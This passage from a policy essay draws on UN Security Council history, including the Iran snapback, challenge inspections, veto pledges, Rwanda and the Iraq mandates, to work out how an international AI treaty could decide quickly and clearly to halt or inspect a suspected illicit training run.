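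Russia could not use its veto to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning, because blocking a resolution to continue sanctions relief would only help bring them back. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions with a veto. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* describes how a permanent member could propose continued relief and then veto its own proposal.

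For any participant with a veto, snapback follows the rule in the table's first row. One such government could restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen Council members believed Iran was complying. That risk was tolerable because the Council had already debated and adopted these sanctions between 2006 and 2010 and could lift them again. It also helped that snapback did not authorize force and that the power to trigger it was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

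The United States was the first to try to use the rule, claiming in 2020 that it could still give notice to restore UN sanctions on Iran even though it had left the nuclear agreement in 2018. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the agreement had not changed the resolution. Nearly every other Security Council member disagreed, and the United States was almost alone in treating the sanctions as restored. The resolution's drafters had listed the participants without specifying what would happen if one left.

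Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the agreement, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, with nine members against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Relief needed nine votes, so its opponents didn't have to use a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the resolution, and all fifteen members voted the same way. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

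Russia and China refused to accept this. After the second vote, the Russian delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. Russia maintained that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's internal dispute procedure. Iran made similar complaints. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and had followed the resolution exactly. On 18 October, Russia, China and Iran declared that the whole resolution had expired.

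The Europeans seem to have had the stronger legal argument, since Resolution 2231 required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance, but that did not get the sanctions enforced.

### After the sanctions returned

Snapback also revived a Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations, but ordinary voting rules applied to both. Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but the members never approved them. Appointments needed consensus, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). *US and allies clash with Russia, China at UN over Iran* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Russia and China tried and failed to stop the Council from discussing Iran, and that the United States accused them of blocking the committee's work. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate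 UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in September the two countries were still resisting attempts to reactivate the committee.

On 17 September 2026, eleven members supported renewing the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it. The sanctions, which freeze Iranian assets and ban arms deals, stayed in effect, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). France said it would study how to enforce them, and the Associated Press mentions a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel. Two permanent members deny that the sanctions exist, although Britain's ambassador insisted in the General Assembly that they bind every state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026).

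The reverse veto therefore protected the legal obligation but not the system for checking who obeyed it. A reverse veto for AI would have to protect the supervising committee as well as the investigators. It would work best for measures that a few willing states can carry out, such as a chip embargo, which could succeed even if Russia ignored it.

The Iranian arrangement's snapback restored sanctions that the Council had already approved, so nobody had to draft new ones during a crisis. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this too. States would adopt a list of measures against any violator when they join, suspend them for members in good standing, and let a notice end the suspension.

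### Voting on an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar default for a much milder step. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state's territory. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its 41 members (31 votes) decide within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

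Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, a state that requests an inspection must win the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council within four days of the request. China had pressed for a high threshold because it worried about abusive inspections based on foreign intelligence.

The two rules differ most when members would rather not take sides. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead if eleven members abstain or stay away, even if all the others want to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 members can prevent an inspection by abstaining or staying away. Governments often avoid accusing a fellow member, as the IAEA's governors have shown, so an AI treaty that needed a vote to start an inspection would probably inspect too little. The chemical convention's rule fits the mountain site better, because a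 false alarm would do little more than disrupt its owners' work for a few days.

But an easy voting rule does not ensure that governments will request inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and no member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Accusers may worry that inspectors will find nothing and seem to clear the suspect, or that the suspect will demand an inspection in return. An AI treaty could let the independent fact-finder request inspections itself, so that no government has to make the accusation. The chemical convention lets its council consider whether a government that abuses the right to request inspections should pay some of the cost,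 and an AI treaty could do the same for reckless requests.

### Asking permanent members to hold back

Since the permanent members are unlikely to ratify an amendment that weakens their veto, other governments have tried to persuade them to use it less. In 2001 ICISS asked them not to veto measures to protect civilians when their vital interests were not involved. The 2005 summit text left out this request, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected.

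France and Mexico revived the idea in 2015. Their declaration proposes that the five permanent members agree, collectively and voluntarily, not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Security Council Report counts 107 states in support, but no permanent member apart from France. The same year, a group of countries called ACT (Accountability, Coherence and Transparency) published a code of conduct for any state that sits on the Council. Signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code is supported by 130 member states, including Britain and France. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since December 1989, so the promise required little change from them. Britain had also insisted on the word "credible", which lets each signatory decide whether a draft qualifies.

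The General Assembly went further in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when it decided to meet within ten working days of any veto unless it was already holding an emergency session on the matter. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the rule. It does not oblige the vetoing state to explain itself, but every vetoing state so far has chosen to speak. By the end of 2025 the Assembly had held thirteen such debates.

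There is little sign that the prospect of a debate deters vetoes. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, though the wars in Gaza and Ukraine would have produced more vetoes under any rule, so this doesn't prove that the debates are useless. The debates also don't always isolate the state that cast the veto. After Russia and China vetoed a draft on the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, speakers disagreed about whether it would have eased or worsened the crisis, according to Anadolu Agency's *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026). A permanent member can also avoid the debate by privately threatening a veto, so that the draft never reaches a vote.

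None of the pledges covers dangerous AI development, because training a model is not an atrocity crime. The permanent members could make a similar but narrower and firmer pledge for AI, promising not to veto any inspection that an independent fact-finder requests. A signatory could not then avoid its commitment by claiming that the request was not credible. France and Britain might well sign, but the pledge would matter little unless the United States and China did too.

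### A reverse veto over American or Chinese projects

Russia and China could vote for snapback in 2015 because it applied to Iran. The United States and China have little reason to accept a snapback that covers their own AI projects. Under the Iranian rule, China could give notice that an American laboratory was breaking the limits, wait thirty days, and veto the resolution that would have spared the laboratory. The United States could do the same to a Chinese laboratory. Each would expect, with some reason, the other to be the biased accuser who always votes to act.

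Two hostile notices could freeze both countries' projects at once. People who fear superintelligence more than losing a race would welcome that, but a government that expects to win would not. In 1946 the United States, which led in nuclear weapons, could offer to give up its veto because it was sure of the votes. The leader in AI could not be sure of them today, and the United States has already told the UN that it rejects centralized control of AI. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by giving each of the two powers a veto in its council.

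Both countries have accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rule, under which they cannot veto a challenge inspection. But a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. Since the United States reserved that power over chemical plants, it would surely want it over the data centres of its most valuable companies.

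A weaker version that covered only an inspection and a thirty-day hold on new chip deliveries might be accepted. It could require notices from two governments that are not allies, or one from the fact-finder. With five honest members, requiring two accusers would still catch 99 percent of real dangers, and false action would fall from 41 to 8 percent. If the alarm was false, the accused country would lose some time, and the accusers could owe it compensation. Washington and Beijing might accept such terms if each worried more about what the other was building than about a month's delay at home.

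They could agree more easily on a reverse veto that applied only to other countries. Each could then start the countdown to action against a project in India or Brazil and veto any attempt to stop the countdown, while its own laboratories stayed exempt. Other governments would have good reason to refuse a treaty on those terms.

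## Deciding fast enough

Governments that agree on sensible voting rules can still vote too late. The run at the mountain site may finish in three weeks, and the Security Council has sometimes taken months to authorize force.

### Five delays

| Crisis | Start of the count | Authorization of force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | 25 June: the North invades | 27 June | 2 days |
| Kuwait, 1990 | 2 August: Iraq invades | 29 November | 119 days |
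| Rwanda, 1994 | 11 January: a UN commander warns of a plan for mass killing | 22 June | 162 days |
| Libya, 2011 | 26 February: the Council's first resolution on the violence | 17 March | 19 days |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 31 January: the Council meets on Russia's military build-up | None: Russia vetoes a draft on 25 February | Never authorized |

The delays are counted from different starting points. For Korea and Kuwait, the count begins with the invasion and leaves out any earlier signs, which makes those responses look faster. Counted from the start of the killing on 6 April, the delay over Rwanda was 77 days.

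The quickest decision, UN Security Council Resolution 83 (1950), owed little of its speed to the Council's procedure. It passed by seven votes to one, with the Soviet Union absent and Egypt and India not taking part. President Truman had ordered American planes and ships to help South Korea earlier that day.

The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the first day and imposed sanctions on the fifth. Resolution 678 (1990) later gave Iraq another 47 days to withdraw before states could use force. The wait was hard on the Kuwaitis, but it probably did the coalition little harm, since the coalition needed months to move an army to Saudi Arabia.

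Libya is the best example of the Council hurrying. France's foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told members that they had "perhaps only a matter of hours", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone five days earlier, and Britain said that NATO and Arab partners were ready to act. India abstained, objecting that the UN's envoy had not yet reported and that the Council had very little clear information. Russia also abstained, complaining that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits would be.

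### Rwanda, 1994

In October 1993 the Council created a peacekeeping force to help carry out a peace agreement between Rwanda's government and the rebel Rwandese Patriotic Front. A survey mission led by the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, who became the force's commander, had estimated that the job would take 4,500 troops. UN officials asked for about 2,500 because they expected the Council to refuse more. The United States had suggested sending 100. The Council also dropped a proposal that the peacekeepers help recover illegal weapons.

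On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a militia tied to the president's party. The informant had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw the rest. The informant offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons, and Dallaire planned to act within 36 hours. A United Nations inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, published these details in 1999.

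Officials in the UN's peacekeeping department, then headed by Kofi Annan, answered within a day. They forbade the raid because they thought it exceeded the mandate, and told Dallaire to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The president of his party reportedly had the militia's weapons handed out faster. The officials did not tell the Security Council about the cable.

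On 6 April attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and within hours soldiers and militia set up roadblocks and began killing opposition politicians and Tutsi. The next day Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, as the militia had intended, and lobbied for the whole force to leave. Nigeria proposed strengthening the force instead. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270.

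By 29 April, when Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider, about 200,000 people were dead. The Council took until 17 May to approve an enlarged force of 5,500, and governments provided so few troops that the force still had only 550 on 25 July. On 20 June, France offered to lead its own operation, and the Council authorized it two days later by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The genocide killed about 800,000 people in roughly a hundred days and ended in July, when the rebels won the war.

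Carlsson's inquiry found that the overriding failure was a lack of resources and will. It concluded that 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, but they were poorly equipped, short of ammunition and badly coordinated. It accepted the officials' narrow reading of the mandate in January, but faulted them for not informing the Council and asking it to consider a stronger mandate. It also criticized the UN's long preoccupation with a ceasefire between the army and the rebels, which did nothing for the civilians the militia was killing.

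### Lack of will and lack of procedure

The dates support the inquiry's emphasis on political will. Under the same voting rules, the Council took 18 days to act on Boutros-Ghali's request but only two to act on France's, because France had troops and wanted to send them. Distance was not an obstacle either, since the first French aircraft reached Kigali on 8 April to evacuate foreigners, and Belgium, Italy and the United States also carried out evacuations.

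Procedure did matter in January, when Dallaire wanted to act but lacked permission. The previous November, he had sent New York draft rules of engagement that allowed his troops to use force against crimes such as executions and attacks on refugees. This would have been a modest advance authorization, but headquarters never formally replied. Dallaire took the silence as approval, while another senior officer thought the rules unrealistic and ignored them. When the killing began, the force did not apply them. Clear rules might have allowed the January raid, though the inquiry did not think that seizing one arms cache could have determined the outcome. They would not have supplied the ammunition and armoured vehicles that Dallaire lacked in April.

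In July 2004 the Security Council gave Sudan thirty days to disarm its allied militias in Darfur, and Sudan did not do so. That September Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate that Sudan's government and the militias had committed genocide, a word the United States had avoided over Rwanda, but he added that this required no new American action. The Council did not authorize a large joint force with the African Union until July 2007, three years after its demand, when Sudan had agreed to it. No permanent member vetoed a resolution on Darfur in that time. China, which bought Sudan's oil, pressed for weaker texts, but hardly any government wanted to send troops into Darfur by force.

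In Syria's case the veto was the obstacle. In October 2011 Russia and China blocked a draft that only raised the possibility of measures against the government. By July 2020 Russia had vetoed sixteen drafts on Syria, ten of them with China. Its diplomats cited Libya, where they thought NATO had gone well beyond what the Council had approved, but Russia also had an ally to protect and might have vetoed the drafts anyway. The questions about Libya the Council left unanswered in its hurry in March 2011 made agreement on Syria harder.

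When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the attacker itself held a veto in the Security Council. The Council had warning, and had met four times on Ukraine in the month before the invasion, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). It voted on a draft resolution the day after the invasion. To gain support, the sponsors had removed the reference to Chapter VII and the finding that Russia had committed aggression, and had changed "condemns" to "deplores", according to PBS's *United Nations Security Council holds meeting as Russian invasion of Ukraine continues*. Eleven members voted in favour, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis* records. Russia's ambassador chaired the meeting because Russia held the Council's monthly presidency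 (UN News, 2022). The sponsors had little room to move faster or ask for less, but the veto still blocked the resolution, and the question passed to the General Assembly.

A deadline helps a body that is willing to act but slow. It would have done little for Darfur and nothing for Ukraine. An AI treaty would probably still need one, because even governments that agree on the danger could lose weeks to routine diplomacy.

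### An AI timeline

MIRI's draft treaty allows far less time than the Security Council usually takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a suspected government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then agrees by consensus to an inspection, the government has 24 hours to open the site. Taken one after another, these limits come to:

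1.5 + 5 + 1 = 7.5 days

If the five days run from the first notice, the total is six. Neither figure includes the council's debate on the inspection, the inspection itself or the ruling that follows, because the draft sets no deadline for them. The suspect must also approve each inspector, although the treaty's technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable ones ready.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections are limited to 84 hours on site unless the inspected state agrees to more. With the same limit, MIRI's procedure would take at least 11 days plus two council decisions. At the mountain site, that would leave ten days for both decisions and the operation. A united council could manage this. If either decision took 19 days, as the one on Libya did, the run would finish before the operation could begin.

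Real training runs give some idea of how generous three weeks is. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or roughly 57 days. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on some 16,000 chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or about 78 days. Both models date from 2024, and a developer with more chips could do the same work sooner. If an intelligence service noticed a 57-day run halfway through, governments would have about four weeks left, and the treaty's procedure would take at least 11 days of that.

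The legal ceiling leaves much less time. Meta's run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 38 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴, so its cluster would have reached that limit in about two days, before the suspect had to explain anything. Enforcement that began only when a large run began would therefore come too late to keep the run under the ceiling. It would have to begin earlier, when inspectors found undeclared chips.

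How much a delay matters also depends on how far AI speeds up AI research. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when that research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. They think substantially superhuman AI might follow within "months or a few years". METR's more recent work at Anthropic found the current speed-up hard to measure even from inside a company, so it isn't safe to assume either months or years. The 162 days the Council spent over Rwanda would leave time to act if that step took three years, but would use up nearly all the available time if it took six months.

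Faster research would also erode the treaty's limits while a council deliberated. The draft assumes a threefold improvement each year, which reduces the computation needed for a given capability by about 9 percent a month. If AI made that progress ten times faster, the monthly reduction would be about 60 percent. There might also be no single training run to interrupt, because existing models would be doing the research.

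### Faster decisions and their costs

Letting an official act before the council meets could save weeks, but one person makes more mistakes than a group. In MIRI's draft, the official could be the Director-General, whose emergency powers would have to expand to include ordering a halt. Suppose the official judges as well as one of the five honest governments described earlier and raises false alarms over 10 percent of harmless projects. If 100 suspicions arise in a year and one is justified, the official would halt about ten harmless projects. Requiring three of the five governments to agree would reduce that to about one. The official would also have a one in five chance of missing the real danger, compared with about one in seventeen for the group.

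Ten mistaken halts a year might be tolerable, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. At $2 per chip-hour, idling a cluster for two weeks would waste about $11 million of computing if it has 16,000 chips, and about $134 million if it has 200,000. The owner would also fall two weeks behind its competitors, which could hurt more. A mistaken strike on the smaller cluster would destroy around $500 million of chips, at the draft's 2025 price, and could kill the people working there. An official's emergency power should therefore extend only to ordering a halt.

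Such a halt could lapse unless the council confirmed it, which would limit the damage from an official who panicked or took sides. Two weeks would be too short, because the steps before a ruling take at least 11 days even without the council's debates. A month seems more realistic. But a lapse would let members avoid deciding, as most of the Council would have preferred to do about Rwanda, and a suspect with a friend on the council could wait for the halt to expire. The thirty-day deadline in the Iran resolution had the opposite fault, because it favoured a stubborn accuser. It might be fairer to let the halt lapse if the suspect lets inspectors in and continue if it refuses. An innocent government could then end the halt without winning a vote, although it would have to show foreigners a site that might hold real secrets.

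The draft has something like this for declared sites. Under Article VII, if the technical body cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off, even if nobody has proved a violation. The rule would not work against a hidden site because the owner would ignore it.

Preparation saves time with less risk of a false alarm. Barnett and Scher list emergency response plans, for both governments and AI projects, among the things researchers should work out before a crisis. For a chip embargo, governments could draft the customs orders, identify the suppliers and pass the necessary laws years ahead, and the embargo would harm nobody unless they decided to impose it. But plans go out of date, and a frightened minister may use a measure mainly because it is ready.

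States could also slow violations down. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world's AI chips and the factories that make them were dismantled. They prefer to keep the chips for safe uses and monitor them, but their draft lets the council cap yearly chip production so that no member can stockpile enough for a quick breakout. A cap could add months to the time available for a decision, while tighter deadlines for replies add days. It would also limit the supply of chips for harmless work.

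Standing forces have a poor record. Carlsson's inquiry welcomed the UN's standby arrangements, under which governments earmark troops in advance, but noted that each government still decides whether to send them. The European Union has kept battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers on call since 2007 but had never deployed one by 2025. A standing team of inspectors and engineers would be cheaper and easier to send, because its members would not have to fight.

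A force kept ready to destroy data centres within hours would be more dangerous than a slower one. A government that expected an attack at any moment might scatter its chips, rush its training run or put its missiles on alert, and its rivals could take any of these steps as proof of guilt. Quick reactions also leave less time to notice a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave a warning of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

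A treaty could therefore set a minimum delay for strikes as well as a maximum. It might give the suspect 48 hours to open the site, unless the fact-finder reported that the run would finish sooner. Thousands of chips are hard to move in two days, and Article X of the draft already lets officials watch a member's site and search vehicles leaving it while inspectors wait for access. But someone could carry the trained model out on a hard drive or send it over a cable, and a strike on the building would then come too late.

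## Wording the mandate

If governments agree to act against the mountain site, the wording of their agreement can matter long after the crisis has passed. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, they relied on permission the Security Council had given in November 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

### Resolution 678, phrase by phrase

The permission in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678 (1990)* is a single sentence of fewer than sixty words. It authorizes "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait", so any state that joined the coalition qualified, and it put nobody in command. The resolution only asked these states to keep the Council "regularly informed". *Bypassing the Security Council* (Lobel and Ratner, 1999), an article on unclear permissions to use force, reports that Malaysia, which had voted in favour, worried two months later that the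 coalition was treating the text as a blank cheque.

If Iraq did not comply "on or before 15 January 1991", states could use force after that date. The sentence granting this permission contains no date by which they had to stop.

The phrase "all necessary means" avoids the word "force" because the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not want an explicit reference to it. The Americans settled for a euphemism that everyone understood. The phrase also sets no limit on methods. Lobel and Ratner would have liked to read it as excluding the bombing of bridges and buildings far from the fighting, but they concede that governments at war would reject such a rule and that it would be hard to apply. They therefore focus on limiting an operation's goals.

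The first goal in Resolution 678 is to uphold "resolution 660 (1990) and all subsequent relevant resolutions". Resolution 660 had demanded that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait. In the preamble, the Council lists ten later resolutions, on matters from sanctions to Kuwait's population register, and complains that Iraq had ignored "the above-mentioned subsequent relevant resolutions". The sentence that grants permission does not have "above-mentioned" before "subsequent". A cautious reader would assume that the Council meant the same ten, but the wording could be read to include any resolution it adopted about Iraq afterwards, such as its 1991 demand that Iraq give up its chemical and biological weapons.

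The last goal, "to restore international peace and security in the area", is the loosest. Lobel and Ratner take "restore" to mean a return to the situation before the invasion, and nearly every member that voted for the resolution explained its vote that way. Others read much more into it. The American lawyer Eugene Rostow thought it might require an allied occupation, and according to an editorial in *The Independent*, it required removing Saddam Hussein. "The area" was no clearer. A UN lawyer who examined the word in an earlier resolution on Iraq found that it had no geographic definition and that its meaning depended on context.

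The Council had used almost the same words about Korea in 1950. When the United States later wanted UN forces to cross into North Korea, it evidently did not want to rely on that phrase alone. It obtained a new resolution from the General Assembly, because the Soviet delegate had returned to the Council and would have vetoed one there.

Resolution 678 passed by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen opposed and China abstaining. American officials had lobbied hard for it, and Yemen later lost American aid over its vote. The wording also helped, because governments that wanted only to free Kuwait could vote for the same sentence as governments with larger aims.

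### A permission that outlived its war

The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991, and the Council then had to decide how much of its permission to use force still applied. The first American draft of Resolution 686, which dealt with the temporary ceasefire, affirmed a right to "resume offensive combat operations" if Iraq disobeyed. Other members objected, and the final text instead referred back to Resolution 678 and affirmed that the earlier resolutions kept their "full force and effect".

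The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, formalized the ceasefire and required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Its preamble welcomes the return of Kuwait's sovereignty and government, which suggests that the Council thought the original job was done. Lobel and Ratner point to further evidence in the negotiations, where members also rejected a provision in the first American draft that would have let the coalition use "all necessary means" to guarantee the border. India had abstained on Resolution 686 because that resolution continued the permission to use force, but it voted for Resolution 687. India said the sponsors had explained that no country could act alone under the earlier resolutions, and no sponsor contradicted this.

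But the Council did not write that the permission had ended, which left room for what lawyers call the revival argument. *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005) sets it out in once-secret advice that Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, gave Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003. Under this argument, Resolution 678 authorized force, and Resolution 687 suspended that authority on conditions without terminating it. The authority would revive if Iraq broke those conditions seriously enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire.

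The argument has some support in the older law of war. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, if one side seriously violates an armistice, the other may denounce it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. The UN's chief lawyer endorsed a version of the argument in 1992. Lobel and Ratner answer that the UN Charter changed the older law, so that states may no longer return to war just because an opponent has broken an agreement. They add that the Council had made the ceasefire with Iraq, so the Council, not individual members of the coalition, had to decide whether Iraq had broken it.

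States used force against Iraq several times between the two wars, on different grounds. From 1991 the United States, Britain and at first France patrolled no-fly zones over parts of the country. Britain justified the zones mainly as a way to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. Supporters of the zones also cited Resolution 688, which condemned Iraq's repression of civilians but did not authorize force. In January 1993 allied aircraft bombed Iraq after the Council's president had condemned Iraq's ceasefire breaches in two statements. These strikes fit the revival argument fairly well, because the Council itself had at least judged that Iraq was in breach.

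The bombing of December 1998 fits it less well. In March of that year the Council had warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it obstructed inspectors, and the sponsors had assured other members that this did not automatically permit force. In November the Council condemned a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687. According to Lobel and Ratner, members had repeatedly refused to use the term "material breach" because they knew that the United States and Britain would treat it as permission. The two governments bombed anyway, and only Japan, of the other thirteen Council members, spoke in support.

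### "Consider" or "decide"

The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation. The resolution found Iraq in "material breach", the term that members had withheld in 1998, and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration "and" a failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, to be reported to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The resolution also recalled that the Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

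The resolution did not specify what would happen if the Council met to consider the situation and agreed on nothing. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, told Goldsmith that month that the Council was basically telling Iraq to comply "or else". Goldsmith replied that the question was who would decide the "or else". *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the report of Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's role in the Iraq War, records the exchange.

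The United States argued that any state could decide for itself whether Iraq was in breach, because this was a question of fact. The US Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded that false statements or omissions would by themselves put Iraq in breach, despite the "and" in paragraph 4. It is dated 7 December, the day Iraq handed over the declaration.

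Goldsmith knew of no other state that shared the American view. Britain had always held that only the Council could judge whether a breach was serious enough to revive the permission. His advice therefore had to consider whether the Council had already made that judgement in paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, and so, in effect, whether the resolution was an advance authorization. If the Council had made the judgement in advance, it was arguably as good as one made after the event.

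The best evidence for the American reading was the word "consider". France and Russia had proposed requiring the Council to "decide" what to do, but the final text left that out. Brollowski (2010), a legal researcher, later sent the Inquiry a submission on the word "consider". However, the text required an "assessment", which would be pointless if nothing depended on it. Goldsmith also noticed that the American reading awkwardly allowed the war to go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed force at its meeting.

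Goldsmith concluded that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without another resolution, but a court might well disagree and a new resolution would be safer. The head of the armed forces and the government's senior civil service lawyer wanted a plainer answer. On 13 March, Goldsmith told colleagues that, on balance, the "better view" was that force would be lawful.

The attorney general's argument still depended on strong evidence that Iraq had failed to cooperate, and he had advised that the inspectors' opinion would be highly significant. On 14 March his office asked for confirmation that Blair believed Iraq was in further breach. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view", without mentioning the inspectors. The Iraq Inquiry could not establish what grounds Blair had relied on. Britain had at first insisted that the Security Council must judge whether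 Iraq was in breach, but in the end it left that judgement to its own prime minister. The cabinet saw a short statement of the legal conclusion but none of the written arguments against it.

Even the allies Britain and the United States justified the war in Iraq differently. According to *Armed Force in Iraq* (Kirgis and O'Connell, 2003), Britain invoked a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions in its letter to the Security Council on 20 March, while the United States argued in its letter that the basis for the ceasefire no longer existed. Neither government relied on a general right to attack future threats. Taft and Buchwald, both State Department lawyers, wrote in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law* that a state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday" become able and willing to attack.

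Most international lawyers rejected the British and American case. Goldsmith admitted that few academics accepted the revival argument. A Dutch commission led by the retired judge Willibrord Davids examined why the Netherlands had supported the war. It found that Resolution 1441 "cannot reasonably be interpreted" as letting individual states use force, according to DW's *Dutch Iraq inquiry* (2010). Britain's Iraq Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal.

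Opponents of the war can cite a rejected 1991 draft that would have let the coalition resume fighting, and supporters can cite a rejected 2002 draft that would have required a further Council decision. The case against the war still seems stronger, because Resolution 1441 does not contain the phrase "all necessary means". By 2002 the Council had used that phrase, or something close to it, for Kuwait, Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda and Bosnia, so its members knew what wording would authorize force.

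### What the ambiguity bought

Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, argues that the members of the Security Council chose ambiguous wording deliberately. Diplomats often adopt words that both sides can accept because each side reads them differently. For example, the French text of the Council's 1967 resolution on the Six-Day War calls for Israel to withdraw from "the" occupied territories, while the English text omits the article. Some governments would accept only one of the two versions.

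The unclear text on Iraq gave Britain a legal argument to offer a doubtful public, and gave the United States Britain as an ally. France and Russia got inspectors back into Iraq and some chance of avoiding war. Byers thinks they also preferred a disputed permission to no resolution at all, because they feared Washington might then justify the war as self-defence against a distant threat, and other states might copy that argument. He calls the result "legal damage control". According to press reports he cites, the French ambassador in Washington advised the Americans in February 2003 not to seek another resolution. Going to war without asking for one would leave the war's legality unclear, while asking and failing would settle the question against them.

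The bargain gained about four months and the return of the inspectors, but it also led to a bitter dispute over whether the Council had approved the war, which no court had the power to settle. China, France and Russia had tried to protect themselves with a joint statement that the resolution allowed no "automaticity" in the use of force. But FindLaw's *Did the Security Council's Recent Iraq Resolution Violate the UN Charter* pointed out that only three of the fifteen members had signed it, and it was not part of the resolution.

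Negotiators discussing the mountain site would also be tempted to write a vague text, since it would be easier to pass in three weeks than a clear one. The text could be vague on some points without much harm, such as how the owners might later apply to get their chips back. But vagueness about whether force is allowed, or about who decides that the trigger has been met, defeats the purpose of an advance authorization because it postpones the argument until the crisis.

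An AI treaty could at least settle how to read an unclear mandate. Byers describes two approaches. Michael Wood, a British government lawyer, looked for the purpose the Council was trying to achieve, which tends to favour enforcement. The German jurist Jochen Frowein argued that because the state under threat never agreed to the text, unclear wording should not count as permission to attack it. Byers prefers this stricter approach, and Lobel and Ratner also want doubtful wording read narrowly. A treaty could adopt their rule in one sentence, stating that a mandate allows only what it expressly permits. Governments that wanted force would then have a reason to ask for it openly.

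### How later mandates narrowed

The Council began to tighten its wording soon after the Gulf War. In June 1994 it limited the French-led operation in Rwanda to two months. A month later it authorized a force to remove Haiti's military rulers. Brazil objected that the text resembled Resolution 678, and Mexico that it had no timetable. But the resolution did name a purpose, and it provided for a UN mission to take over once the country was stable and secure, which the Council found it to be in January 1995. When the Council authorized a NATO-led force in Bosnia in December 1995, it planned to end the permission after a year, subject to a review. It also listed, by number, the earlier permissions that would lapse when the new force took over, so that nobody could revive them.

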